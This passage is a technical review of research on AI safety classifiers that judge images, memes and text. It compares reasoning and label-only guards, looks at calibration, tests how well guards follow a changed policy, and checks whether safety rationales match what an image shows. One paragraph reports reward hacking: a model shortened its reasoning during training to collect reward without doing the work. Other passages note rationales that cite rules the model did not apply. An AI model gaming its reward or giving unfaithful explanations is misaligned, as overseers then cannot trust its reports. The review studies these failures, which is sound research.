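Mei and colleagues reason that a good explanation should lead to a sharp and correct decision, so the bonus depends on both the correctness of the answer and its entropy. Entropy is zero when the model is certain, and about 0.69 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A correct answer earns the full bonus of 0.2 if entropy is below 0.1, which means the model was at least about 98% sure. The bonus shrinks to zero as entropy rises to 0.5, where the model is about 80% sure. A wrong answer loses 0.05 if the model was at least about 98% sure, and earns the 0.2 bonus if the model was less than about 80% sure.

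On Hateful Memes, the manual raised the score from 74.5% to 75.8%, ordering the practice raised it to 78.4%, and the entropy reward raised it to 81.1%. The final score is well above that of the label-only version, but that version did not get the manual, the ordered practice or any reinforcement learning. Mei and colleagues show that a model that explains first can be accurate, but not that the explanations made it accurate. The best earlier system that gives only a label, RA-HMD, scores 80.2% on the same test.

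ProKDA trains a meme detector in three stages. The training material comes from other models, which look up background knowledge on Wikipedia and explain what a meme's text, its picture and the two together mean. The detector first learns to reproduce this material along with the label, then to give the label directly. In the third stage, it trains on the memes it was least sure about, with the correct label as the preferred answer and the opposite label as the rejected one. The final model gives its verdict without writing an explanation first, so any benefit from the explanations must come through training.

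Writing a reason does seem to make the verdict somewhat more accurate. The second and third stages, which use no explanations, brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 80.3% on Hateful Memes, compared with 75.2% for the label-only baseline. Adding the first stage brought it to 83.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from extra practice on uncertain cases, and about three points came from the first stage's background material. That material also contained facts and attack targets that the labels didn't provide, so even those three points may come more from knowledge than from reasoning.

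*MemeIntel* (2025) also splits training into stages, instead of teaching labels and explanations at the same time. It reports accuracy 2.2 points above the previous best on Hateful Memes and 1.4 points above on ArMeme, a set of Arabic memes for detecting propaganda. The previous best systems differ from *MemeIntel* in many other ways, so the gains can't be credited to staging alone.

### Before and after fine-tuning

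Kmainasi and colleagues tested reasoning on the same two datasets, starting with nine models they had not fine-tuned. Asking the models to reason first raised macro-F1 by an average of 2.2 points on Hateful Memes and 7.9 points on ArMeme, which has four labels. Seven of the nine models improved on each dataset.

Some of the models performed poorly without reasoning. Llama 3.2, for example, put about 95% of the Arabic test items in the "not a meme" category. Fine-tuning on a few thousand labels would also correct a failure like that, which may be why reasoning helps less after training.

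The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write private reasoning, then a label, then an explanation. In the supervised stage, adding GPT-4.1's reasoning to the training examples raised macro-F1 from 77% to 78% on Hateful Memes and from 51% to 54% on ArMeme. After GRPO, models first trained with and without that reasoning both scored 79% on Hateful Memes. On ArMeme, the model trained with the reasoning scored 57.7%, and one that had learned only from labels and short explanations scored 57.9%.

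During GRPO, the model's answers grew shorter as its reward went up, especially on ArMeme. Kmainasi and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the model was getting the reward without doing the reasoning. It also suggests that the model didn't need much reasoning to get the label right. Adding a reward for reasoning above a minimum length still raised the scores, to 80% and 59.7%. Most of these results come from a single training run, so differences of a point or two are uncertain.

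The best label-only classifier reached 78.0% accuracy on Hateful Memes, four points below the reasoning model, and 76.6% on ArMeme, four points above it. On ArMeme, their macro-F1 scores were nearly equal because the reasoning model did better on the rarer labels. As in the ExPO-HM comparison, the label-only model also had less training of other kinds.

### What reasoning does to confidence

All these scores describe a guard at one threshold, and a platform may need a different threshold. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 15% of a million harmless images. To avoid those 150,000 false alarms, the platform raises the threshold until the guard flags only 1% of harmless images. The guard is useful only if it still catches a good share of harmful images at that threshold.

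Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested this on text. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's data and recorded the probability it gave to "unsafe", either immediately or after writing its reasoning. With reasoning and the usual 50% threshold, the model caught 76.9% of harmful texts and flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. When the threshold was set to flag only 1% of harmless texts, the model caught 13.8% of harmful ones with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

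The scores after reasoning were nearly all close to 0 or 1, even when they were wrong. If a harmless text and a harmful one both score 0.99, no threshold will separate them. Chegini and colleagues also cut the reasoning off after each token to see how the probability changed. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% by the end of the reasoning.

This is partly because the number is the probability of "unsafe" after one particular rationale, not an average over all the rationales the critic might write. Once the critic has written that a text is harmful, it is almost certain to answer "unsafe", however doubtful the case was at the start. Averaging over several rationales could make the number reflect some of that doubt, though resampling seldom changes the verdict.

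Reasoning guards from the GuardReasoner family have the same problem. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Na found that LeanGuard had a recall of 44.8% and a reasoning guard had 10.1%. In the comparison with images, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1.

ResponseGuard's scores are much better calibrated, meaning that its confidence more closely matches how often it is right. The average gap between the two is 4.3 percentage points. A platform can use such scores to decide which cases to pass to a person. If it passes on the half of cases where ResponseGuard's confidence is lowest, the model's error rate on the rest falls from 17.2% to 5.5%. On images it falls from 20.1% to 8.4%.

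Chegini and colleagues tried several ways to recover the lost recall:

- They asked QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. At 1% false alarms this gave 15.5% recall with reasoning, no better than the token probabilities (16.8%) and far below the token probabilities without reasoning (30.6%).
- They told the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. Recall on one dataset rose from 21.5% to 40.1%, but answering without reasoning still did better overall.
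- They averaged the scores from the two modes. This matched or beat the better mode, but the test was on detecting made-up answers, not unsafe content.

The entropy reward in ExPO-HM is supposed to discourage confident mistakes, and it does make the model less sure when it is wrong than when it is right. But the average entropy of its wrong answers is still only 0.048, which corresponds to a probability of about 99% for the answer it chose. A platform would probably struggle to set a strict threshold.

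In *Reasoning's Razor*, reasoning raised accuracy at the usual threshold, by as much as 11.1 points in the fine-tuned models, which seems to contradict Na's finding. The results probably differ because Chegini and colleagues switched reasoning off in models that had learned to reason, whereas Na trained a separate model to answer directly. In Chegini and colleagues' safety experiment, fine-tuning made answers with reasoning 2.9 points more accurate and answers without reasoning 3.1 points less accurate.

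### Reasoning only when it changes the answer

A critic could also reason about some cases and answer the rest directly. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trained text guards to make that choice. Each guard receives a message and a list of written policies, predicts how hard each policy will be to apply, and reasons only about the hard ones.

The guard's reward depends on whether reasoning made a difference to its verdict. Each time the guard reasons about a policy during GRPO, the training software also has it judge the same message and policy without reasoning, then compares the two verdicts.

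| Verdict without reasoning | Verdict with reasoning | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | +1.5 |
| Right | Right | +1.0 if the case is hard, +0.8 if easy |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.25 |

The guard scores +1.0 for a correct verdict without reasoning on a case it predicted to be easy. The label "hard" is based on how often three other models disagreed about the case. A larger model also rates the quality of the reasoning, which can raise or lower the score by up to half. The rating can't raise the score for needless reasoning, because otherwise the guard could score higher with an elegant but unnecessary rationale than with a quick correct answer.

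In a version based on a small Gemma model, the trained guard reasoned about roughly a third of the policies and had an F1 of about 80%. Without the comparison in the reward, it ended up reasoning about nearly all of them, with about the same F1. Late in training, reasoning corrected 23% of the verdicts it was used on and made 17% wrong that would otherwise have been right. It didn't change whether the other 60% were correct.

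Reasoning helped almost entirely on hard policies, where it added seven to nine points to F1 before the GRPO stage. F1 on easy policies stayed between 85% and 90% in every setup. In a second guard, based on a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model, reasoning raised F1 on hard policies from 21.8% to 44.9% after training.

Writing a reason hardly changes the Gemma guard's scores on standard safety benchmarks. Its average across five of them is 89.8% without reasoning and 90.0% with it, while the time per message rises from 2.64 to 11.55 seconds. On the researchers' own test, which uses policies from categories left out of training, the score rises from 86.6% to 88.2% with reasoning.

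More reasoning can also make verdicts worse. Kazemi Rad and colleagues ran the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard at three levels of reasoning effort, and its average F1 fell from 90.5% at the lowest to 82.0% at the highest, where it wrote about 1,600 tokens per answer. Some of that drop could come from cut-off or badly formatted answers rather than worse judgement.

### Are the tests too easy?

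Na suggests that reasoning and label-only guards tie either because moderation doesn't need reasoning or because the benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to help. Several of Na's results support the second explanation, since they suggest that the benchmarks require little multi-step reasoning. LeanGuard comes within about 0.6 points of GuardReasoner-1B when trained on a quarter of the data, and matches it when limited to 512 tokens of each conversation. A single direction in LeanGuard's internal vectors separates harmful from harmless inputs with an AUC of 92.6%.

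The image-only test is harder, and the three guards compared above score 66% to 71% on it. But some of its labels are the disputed ones from UnsafeBench, and reasoning can't find a right answer where people don't agree on one.

A label-only guard is therefore at least as good a choice when the idea of harm is fixed and there are plenty of labelled examples, and it needs much less compute. Reasoning looks more useful when a model has had no training on the task, or when the policy is new and hard to apply. Na predicts that it should help with rules that have several conditions. LlavaGuard's policy has many such rules, but LlavaGuard gives its verdict before its reason, and neither guard in the image comparison takes a written policy, so their results don't test this prediction.

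Researchers could test this directly by training the same vision-language model on LlavaGuard's data in three ways: verdict only, verdict then reason, and reason then verdict. This would take little compute, since LlavaGuard's training runs took only a few hours each. The most informative test images would be those where two rules conflict, such as the press photograph of a flood victim.

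## Does the critic apply the policy it is given?

A critic can memorise which kinds of picture its annotators called unsafe, or it can judge the picture by the policy in its prompt. Both kinds of critic can score equally well on a test that uses the same policy as the training data, but the difference appears when the policy changes. For example, a critic that has only learned LlavaGuard's labels would pass a picture of an armed soldier at a checkpoint even on a children's site that forbids every picture of a gun.

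A critic's rationale doesn't show whether it applied the policy it was given. Training rationales mention rules, so a critic learns to mention rules whether or not it used them. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from QwenGuard, a version of LlavaGuard built on a Qwen model. The picture shows an old revolver in what looks like a museum, and the policy in the prompt allows guns in museum exhibits. QwenGuard rated the picture unsafe and wrote that the policy forbids promoting the use of weapons. That resembles the weapons rule in LlavaGuard's own policy, but the rule printed with the example is about violent and hateful ideologies.

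Piao and colleagues' own model correctly rated the revolver safe, and its output included the museum setting. But the output also listed the absence of "promotion of helplessness, or inefficient distraction", which has nothing to do with the printed rule either. A better test is to keep the picture, change the policy and check whether the verdict changes when it should.

### LlavaGuard's exception test

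Helff and colleagues test this with their policy exceptions, the samples that pair an unsafe image with a statement that its category is exempt. The policy exception rate is the share of these samples that a model correctly calls safe. The policy exception score is the harmonic mean of that rate and balanced accuracy:

score = 2 × rate × balanced accuracy / (rate + balanced accuracy).

Their results table contains the score and the balanced accuracy but not the rate. Rearranging the formula recovers it:

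rate = score × balanced accuracy / (2 × balanced accuracy − score).

For the 7-billion-parameter LlavaGuard, this gives 89.85 × 90.84 / (181.68 − 89.85), or about 89%.

The exception rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that ignores the exemption gives the same verdict as under the default policy, so it gets an exception right whenever it would have wrongly judged the image safe under that policy. Its exception rate should therefore be about 100% minus its recall. The third column of the table gives this baseline.

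| Model | Exception rate | Expected if it ignored the exemption | Exception score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 89% | 9% | 89.9% |
| LlavaGuard 0.5B | 86% | 13% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 44% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 100% | 99% | 66.9% |
| Llava-OneVision 7B, untuned | 72% | 71% | 66.0% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 55% | 55% | 60.2% |
| ImageGuard | 17% | 17% | 27.0% |

LlavaGuard is 80 points above its baseline, so the exemption clearly affects its verdicts. GPT-4o also responds to the exemption, without training on such samples. ImageGuard's rate is exactly what it would be if it ignored the exemption. Helff and colleagues also ran ImageGuard with its default policy and found that it performed much the same, which they take as a sign that it has overfitted to one fixed policy.

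Llama Guard 3 Vision gets every exception right because it labels nearly everything safe. A model that always answered "safe" would have an exception rate of 100%, a balanced accuracy of 50% and an exception score of 66.7%. That exception score is higher than those of three models in the table, including ImageGuard, even though ImageGuard catches most unsafe images.

The test rewards leniency because every exception changes the right answer from unsafe to safe. It has no images that are safe under the default policy but unsafe under a stricter one, so it can't show whether LlavaGuard would block the image of the soldier on the children's site.

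The exceptions also exempt a whole category at a time, in similar wording. To pass, LlavaGuard only has to match the exempt category to the picture's category. Helff and colleagues say users can also adjust the policy by moving single items between the "should not" and "can" lists. A platform might allow pictures that promote alcohol but not tobacco. The exception rate doesn't measure how well LlavaGuard handles such a change.

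### Five policies for the same pictures

In a paper published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, Piao and colleagues introduced SafeEditBench, a benchmark that includes stricter policies. They took unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set and used an AI image editor to remove only the harmful part, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. This gave about 60 pairs of nearly identical pictures. People then labelled each picture under five policies, from L1, the most permissive, to L5, the strictest.

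According to the supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Google's Gemini model generated the policies, and none of them appeared in the training data. The L1 policy allows hateful political speech and graphic violence in art, but forbids posting a person's photograph and location with a call to assault them. No picture in the benchmark violates L1. The L5 policy forbids even a kiss, and 59% of the pictures violate it.

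The table gives accuracy for L1 and F1 for L5, plus an overall score across all five policies. Piao and colleagues trained the two "RL" versions with GRPO, starting from the untuned Qwen model in the first row.

| Model | L1, most permissive | L5, strictest | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, untuned | 47.5% | 70.3% | 48.7% |
| RL on LlavaGuard's data | 44.1% | 64.7% | 45.6% |
| RL with edited image pairs | 54.2% | 66.2% | 49.4% |
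| LlavaGuard 7B | 49.2% | 64.6% | 44.2% |
| GLM-4V 9B, untuned | 0% | 73.4% | 41.2% |
| QwenGuard 7B | 16.1% | 52.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama Guard | 100% | 0% | 22.7% |

Safety training on LlavaGuard's data made models worse at following new policies than the untuned Qwen model. Adding edited pairs to the training raised the score slightly above the untuned model's.

A model that gives the same answer for every picture can still score well on a single policy. Llama Guard's scores are consistent with calling almost everything safe. GLM-4V, a general-purpose model, got no picture right under L1, where every picture is safe, yet it has the highest L5 score in the table. A model that flagged every picture would score about 74% on L5, since most of the pictures are unsafe under that policy.

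### Supervised training or reinforcement learning?

Piao and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning ties a model to the policy in its training data, and that reinforcement learning generalises better because the model learns from its own answers. They tested this by training the Qwen model on one policy at a time. The table below gives its score on the policy it was trained on and its average score on the other four, calculated from their results.

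| Training policy | Version | Score on that policy | Average on the other four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Untuned | 47.5% | 49.8% |
| L1 | Supervised | 100% | 0% |
| L1 | RL | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| L4 | Untuned | 70.9% | 43.9% |
| L4 | Supervised | 73.7% | 44.2% |
| L4 | RL | 75.2% | 43.7% |
| L5 | Untuned | 70.3% | 44.1% |
| L5 | Supervised | 84.4% | 43.5% |
| L5 | RL | 72.9% | 42.6% |

Supervised training on L1 failed badly because every L1 label is "safe", which taught the model to give one answer. Reinforcement learning avoided this collapse partly because the model learned very little, with accuracy on L1 itself rising by less than three points. When the model was trained on L4 or L5, the two methods did about equally well on the other policies, but supervised training was much better at teaching L5.

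The comparison with QwenGuard is better evidence for reinforcement learning, because both models used the same LlavaGuard data. QwenGuard, the supervised model, did better on LlavaGuard's test (84.6% against 71.8%), but the reinforcement learning model did better on SafeEditBench. It also averaged 57.0% on four general vision benchmarks, the same as the untuned model, while QwenGuard fell to 36.0%. When asked how many cars were approaching in a street scene, QwenGuard replied with a safety assessment. Reinforcement learning seems to preserve the base model's ability to follow instructions, but with lower accuracy on the training policy. As with GuardReasoner-VL, the reward doesn't depend on the rationale's content.

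The full version of the method, SafeGuard-VL, adds an earlier stage in which the model learns to describe about 100,000 unsafe images in explicit detail. The full version raised F1 on UnsafeBench from 41.7% to 72.2%. Because UnsafeBench has one fixed set of labels, this shows that the model recognises harmful content better, but not that it applies a given policy better.

### Both answers have to be right

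A paired score removes the advantage of always giving the same answer. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 265 images with about seven or eight prompts. Each prompt contains seven rules, one for each category of risk, and an image is unsafe if it breaks any of them. The rules vary with the setting, so a medical site might permit nudity in an educational picture that a family site would block.

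Song and colleagues labelled the images by having three vision-language models answer factual questions about each one, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting. They wrote each rule as a small program and ran it on the majority answers. An image's label therefore changes only when the rule does. People who judged the images without seeing these labels agreed with them 89% of the time.

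The policy shift score uses pairs of prompts that have the same image and risk category but opposite correct answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both prompts correctly. A model that always gives the same verdict for an image scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

| Model | F1 | Policy shift score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 59.2% | 3.2% |
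| SafeGuard-VL 7B, RL only | 51.0% | 4.0% |
| QwenGuard 7B | 39.2% | 9.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 57.9% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 76.9% | 72.1% |

The four existing guards in the table do much worse than random guessing, which suggests that they usually give an image the same verdict regardless of the rules. This is less surprising for GuardReasoner-VL, which was not trained on written policies, than for QwenGuard, which was.

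PolicyShiftGuard, Song and colleagues' own model, learns from similar pairs. In its first stage, the order and names of the rules vary at random, so the model can't rely on a rule's position. The second stage adds a penalty:

max(0, m − [s(unsafe | strict policy) − s(unsafe | permissive policy)]).

Here s is the model's score for "unsafe", and m is the margin by which that score should be higher under the strict policy. Without this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 dropped from 76.9% to 59.2%, so extra training examples alone don't explain the gain.

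PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy fell from 86.3% on the kinds of policy it had trained on to 69.9% on policies left out of training. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate on the left-out policies, at 78.3%, although PolicyShiftGuard still had the higher policy shift score.

These results also bear on Na's prediction that reasoning should help with complicated rules. As with memes, reasoning helped a model that had not been trained for the task. Letting an untuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reason first raised its policy shift score from 4.4% to 17.8%, but increased the time per image from about 0.1 to 20 seconds. A model trained on suitable examples did better without reasoning. At the end of the first training stage, the 7-billion-parameter PolicyShiftGuard had an F1 of 72.9% when trained to give only a verdict and 64.0% when trained to reason first.

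### Adding and removing rules

SingGuard is a family of guards from Ant Group that can check content against the supplied policy one rule at a time. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes three modes. In fast mode, the model gives a verdict and names the rule the content breaks. In slow mode, it gives a provisional verdict, marks each rule as broken, not broken or not applicable, and then gives a final answer. In hybrid mode, it reasons only when it is unsure of the provisional verdict.

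Bai and colleagues exclude the first token from the reinforcement learning update so that the reasoning doesn't simply defend the provisional verdict. The reward for the final answer is 0.8 for the correct verdict plus 0.2 for the correct rule. Unlike GuardReasoner-VL's reward, this encourages the model to name the right rule, but it doesn't check the intermediate reasoning.

The team tested this with 2,000 examples, divided equally among four kinds of policy change. The table gives accuracy.

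| Effect of the change | Qwen3-VL 8B, untuned | SingGuard, fast | SingGuard, slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe content stays unsafe | 52.4% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe content stays safe | 94.4% | 89.2% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe content becomes safe | 73.8% | 68.0% | 72.2% |
| Safe content becomes unsafe | 38.0% | 54.2% | 57.0% |
| **Average** | 64.7% | 72.0% | 74.2% |

The fourth row shows results for the kind of change that LlavaGuard's exceptions leave out, which is the hardest for all three. Even in slow mode, SingGuard misses 43% of the content that a new rule forbids. It does no better than the untuned model when a rule change makes unsafe content safe, so its whole advantage comes from content it should flag. Slow mode scores about two points higher than fast mode but takes 7.28 seconds per item instead of 0.43.

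SingGuard also does well on image tests with fixed labels. Its 4-billion-parameter version averages an F1 of 91.4% over six of them, compared with 85.7% for GuardReasoner-VL and 78.1% for LlavaGuard. The three SingGuard models score lower on UnsafeBench (77.8% to 80.0%) than on hateful memes (84.7% to 85.7%), although Bai and colleagues call memes the hardest of the six tests for every model. Memes are, however, one of the two tests on which GuardReasoner-VL beats the SingGuard models. Because its labels are fixed, the meme test can't test whether a guard would follow a platform's own definition of hate.

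### From the policy to the reason to the verdict

These tests all score the verdict or the name of the rule. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) also scores the rationale for "policy execution consistency", which has two parts. Policy grounding means that the rationale applies the policy correctly to the content, which is close to being policy-correct as defined earlier. Decision entailment means that the verdict follows from the rationale.

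A guard can fail at either step. It might describe the soldier accurately but misstate the policy as forbidding all weapons. This is a safety attribution error, and the wrong verdict follows logically from it. Or the guard might explain that lawful weapons are allowed and then answer "unsafe" anyway. Wang, Chu and colleagues call this mismatch over-enforcement. Under-enforcement is the reverse, where the rationale identifies a violation but the verdict is "safe".

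An AI judge scores the two parts, and the overall score is

consistency = λ × grounding + (1 − λ) × entailment,

where λ sets the balance. The decision entailment scale runs from 1 to 10. A weighted average can hide a serious failure. If both parts had the same scale and weight, a rationale that scored 4 for grounding and 10 for entailment would get a respectable 7.

To produce training data for ConsisGuard, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was given a safety policy, a text and the correct label, and wrote a rationale. Only examples with high consistency scores were used to fine-tune Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

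The next stage works on the model's internal activity. The team identified which attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, matter most for writing the rationale and which matter most for the verdict. Averaging and summing their activity gives two vectors, r for the rationale and y for the verdict. Highly consistent examples supply the target vectors r* and y*, and training adds the penalty

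‖r − r*‖² + ‖y − y*‖² + η × ‖(y − r) − (y* − r*)‖².

The last term, with weight η, is meant to preserve the relationship between reasoning and deciding. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over five tests of users' prompts and five of AI responses. The last row shows results with direct preference optimization, the method SafeVision uses in its final stage, in place of the internal penalty.

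| Version | F1, prompts | Consistency, prompts | F1, responses | Consistency, responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 69.9% | 8.02 | 68.1% | 8.42 |
| Filtered rationales only | 81.1% | 9.11 | 80.8% | 9.09 |
| Full ConsisGuard | 81.6% | 9.39 | 81.7% | 9.41 |
| Preference optimization | 80.7% | 9.65 | 80.9% | 9.71 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from fine-tuning on the filtered rationales. The internal penalty adds less than a point of F1 and about 0.3 points of consistency. The consistency gain is hard to interpret because the paper reports two different consistency scores for the same untuned model on prompts, 8.02 and 8.39. Preference optimization produced the most consistent answers but slightly worse verdicts, so a high consistency score doesn't guarantee a correct judgement. ConsisGuard also beats GuardReasoner 8B, which had no such training, by less than a point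 of F1.

Wang, Chu and colleagues used one fixed policy throughout, with 25 risk categories. They say ConsisGuard receives this policy when in use, but the prompt template they print for that has no place for it. Their results therefore don't show that the model would adapt to a rewritten policy.

They also tested it only on text, where the judge can compare the rationale with the words under review. A judge without access to an image can't check the critic's description against it. If the critic described an ambulance beside the soldier when there was none, its rationale could still apply the policy correctly to that description, and the verdict could follow from the rationale.

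## Does the explanation describe what is in the picture?

A judge that can see the image should catch objects that an explanation invents. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang et al., November 2026) used such a judge to check how vision-language models explain their verdicts on memes. About a quarter of the statements describing the image had no support in it, and methods that made the verdicts more accurate usually didn't reduce that share. Training models to satisfy the judge cut it to about 4%, though some of that drop may come from the explanations becoming less detailed.

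### Checking one fact at a time

The check follows *FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023), a method for measuring how well a free-form answer matches an image. It takes the verdict off the critic's output and processes the rest in three steps:

1. Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, sorts the parts of each sentence into descriptive and analytical. Only the descriptive parts go further. Judgements and guesses drop out, so "possibly a checkpoint" should not count.
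2. The same model splits the descriptive parts into atomic facts, each with a single piece of information.
3. Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model, receives the image and one fact at a time, and answers yes or no to whether the image supports it.

The visual evidence score is the number of supported facts divided by the number of all facts. The rationale with the invented ambulance contains five facts:

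| Atomic fact | Supported by the image? |
| --- | --- |
| There is a soldier | Yes |
| There is a rifle | Yes |
| There is an ambulance | No |
| The soldier stands beside the ambulance | No |
| The rifle points at the ground | Yes |

The score is 3/5, or 60%. One invented detail counts as two errors here, because the fourth fact depends on the third. A wrong claim about where the rifle points would count as only one error, although it matters far more to the weapons rule.

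A true statement can also count against the critic. One rationale in the paper correctly names Chris Barrie as the actor who plays Rimmer in the sitcom *Red Dwarf*, but Wang and colleagues list this as a hallucination because the image carries no actor credit. This standard is awkward for memes, which often make sense only to someone who recognises the people in them. The same rationale also contains plain mistakes, such as describing a checked bonnet as a Santa hat.

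### Right facts, wrong harm

To check separately whether a rationale misstates the harm, Wang and colleagues take only rationales with no unsupported visual facts and compare the stated harm with the dataset's label. They count three kinds of error:

- Over-flagging: the meme is harmless, but the critic calls it harmful and gives a harm that isn't there.
- Under-flagging: the meme is harmful, but the critic calls it harmless and explains that nothing is wrong.
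- Mis-attribution: the critic correctly calls the meme harmful but gets the harm wrong. For example, it might write that a meme attacks a politician when the real target is a religious community.

The safety attribution score is

1 − (over-flagging rate + under-flagging rate + mis-attribution rate) / 3.

When Qwen3-VL-8B judged memes about COVID-19, the three rates were 10.4%, 1.3% and 14.3%. Their average is 8.7%, so the score is 91.3%.

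### Better verdicts without better descriptions

The study used four meme datasets. *MOMENTA* (Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) introduced two of them, Harm-C (on COVID-19) and Harm-P (on US politics). Both label each harmful meme's target as an individual, an organisation, a community or society. The other two are MAMI, which labels the type of misogyny, and PrideMM, from which Wang and colleagues used the stance label.

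In the baseline, direct reasoning, the model receives the meme and a one-sentence definition of harm, describes what it sees, explains its reasoning and then gives a verdict. Wang and colleagues compared this with eight more elaborate methods. Three add analysis steps. U-CoT+ turns the meme into text and reasons over that, MIND retrieves similar memes and has two copies of the model debate, and ALARM gathers clues from memes that are easy to judge. The other five (Visual CoT, DyFo, ZoomEye, DeepEyes and Thyme) let the model inspect parts of the image, for instance by cropping it.

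All five underlying models come from Alibaba's Qwen family. The comparison leaves out LlavaGuard and GuardReasoner-VL, so it mostly covers general-purpose models used as critics. The table gives visual evidence scores for direct reasoning.

| Model | Harm-C | Harm-P | MAMI | PrideMM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.3% | 76.4% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 69.1% | 74.5% | 80.6% | 73.8% |
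| Qwen3-VL 8B | 72.5% | 73.4% | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 85.5% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 71.8% | 72.5% | 78.4% | 72.8% |

The larger Qwen2.5-VL model described the memes slightly less accurately than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen3-VL model described them slightly more accurately. Size did help with the other kind of error, as the larger model in both families had the higher safety attribution score on every dataset.

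More accurate verdicts rarely came with better descriptions. On the 7-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues tested seven of the eight methods on four datasets, which gives 28 comparisons with direct reasoning. Accuracy rose in 22 of them, but the visual evidence score fell in 19 of those 22. Many of the falls were tiny, but on Harm-C, U-CoT+ lowered the score from 73.3% to 63.9% while raising accuracy from 66.4% to 72.0%. This is probably because its later steps work from a text description and can't check details against the picture. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) found that outside safety, too, a model's final accuracy did not show whether its reasoning steps matched the image.

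The verdicts in this study were often poor. The Harm-C test set has 354 memes, 230 of them harmless, so a model that always answered "harmless" would score 65.0%. Direct reasoning scored 66.4% with the smallest model and between 60.5% and 65.0% with the other four. Thyme, which involves training the model, reached 78.9% accuracy, but its visual evidence score was still only 71.4%, so poor judgement may not be the only reason for poor explanations.

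### Small details and badly aimed crops

Wang and colleagues also sorted the atomic facts into three types. Visual facts are mostly about which things are present, attribute facts about their properties, and relation facts about how they interact. Attribute and relation facts failed more often than visual facts across the datasets and methods. This suggests that a critic would be more reliable about whether there is a rifle than about where it points, which often decides whether the picture is safe.

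The paper is inconsistent about which facts are visual and which are attribute facts, though. The main text treats the number of objects as a visual fact, but the appendix classes counts and colours as attribute facts and all other attributes as visual facts. The result for relations is therefore easier to interpret than the result for attributes.

Tools for looking more closely at the image should help with such details, but the models rarely used them well. DyFo lets a model crop or rotate the image or extract its text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B used a tool on 21% to 28% of the memes, depending on the dataset, and made a "focused" crop on only 12% to 15%. A crop counts as focused if it covers less than 85% of the picture, so even these crops may have included most of it.

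Qwen3-VL-32B used the tools most, on 51% to 66% of the memes. This did not improve its visual evidence scores, which were one to five points lower with DyFo than with direct reasoning on all four datasets. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) suggests a cause for models that learn to reason with images through reinforcement learning: the reward encourages them to include visual steps, whether or not those steps are correct.

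### TCG-RL: rewarding rationales that match the image

Wang and colleagues propose tool-contrastive grounding reinforcement learning (TCG-RL) as a remedy. It uses GRPO, which scores each answer against others for the same input, but adds the visual evidence score to the reward.

Before training begins, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes a rationale for every training meme without tools, and the judge scores it. This reference score stays fixed. During training, the model writes eight answers per meme and can crop, resize or rotate the image. Each answer's visual evidence score, F, is compared with the reference score for that meme:

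- If F exceeds the reference by more than a tolerance ε, the answer earns a bonus.
- If F falls short by more than ε, it incurs a penalty of the same size.
- Otherwise, this part of the reward is zero.

The total reward is a weighted sum of four parts: correct format, correct verdict, the grounding score, and this bonus or penalty. Suppose the reference rationale for the soldier is the one with the ambulance, which scores 0.6, and ε is 0.1. A new rationale with four out of four facts supported scores 1.0 and gets the bonus, while one with two out of five supported scores 0.4 and gets the penalty.

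The comparison is meant to reward tool use only when it improves the rationale. But the formula, as written, does not depend on whether the answer used a tool. A model that drops the ambulance from its rationale without re-examining the picture earns the same bonus as one that zooms in and finds no ambulance.

The next table compares TCG-RL with other ways of using the same 7-billion-parameter model. Plain GRPO leaves out the grounding rewards. The accuracy and attribution columns are averages over the four datasets, calculated from the paper's results. The four columns between them give visual evidence scores.

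| Method | Accuracy | Harm-C | Harm-P | MAMI | PrideMM | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct reasoning | 63.7% | 73.3% | 76.4% | 81.4% | 75.7% | 76.5% |
| Plain GRPO | 70.4% | 71.2% | 74.8% | 79.9% | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| Thyme | 74.2% | 71.4% | 76.2% | 80.7% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| TCG-RL without the comparison | 72.3% | 81.9% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 79.9% |
| TCG-RL | 74.4% | 94.5% | 97.0% | 97.8% | 95.8% | 81.0% |

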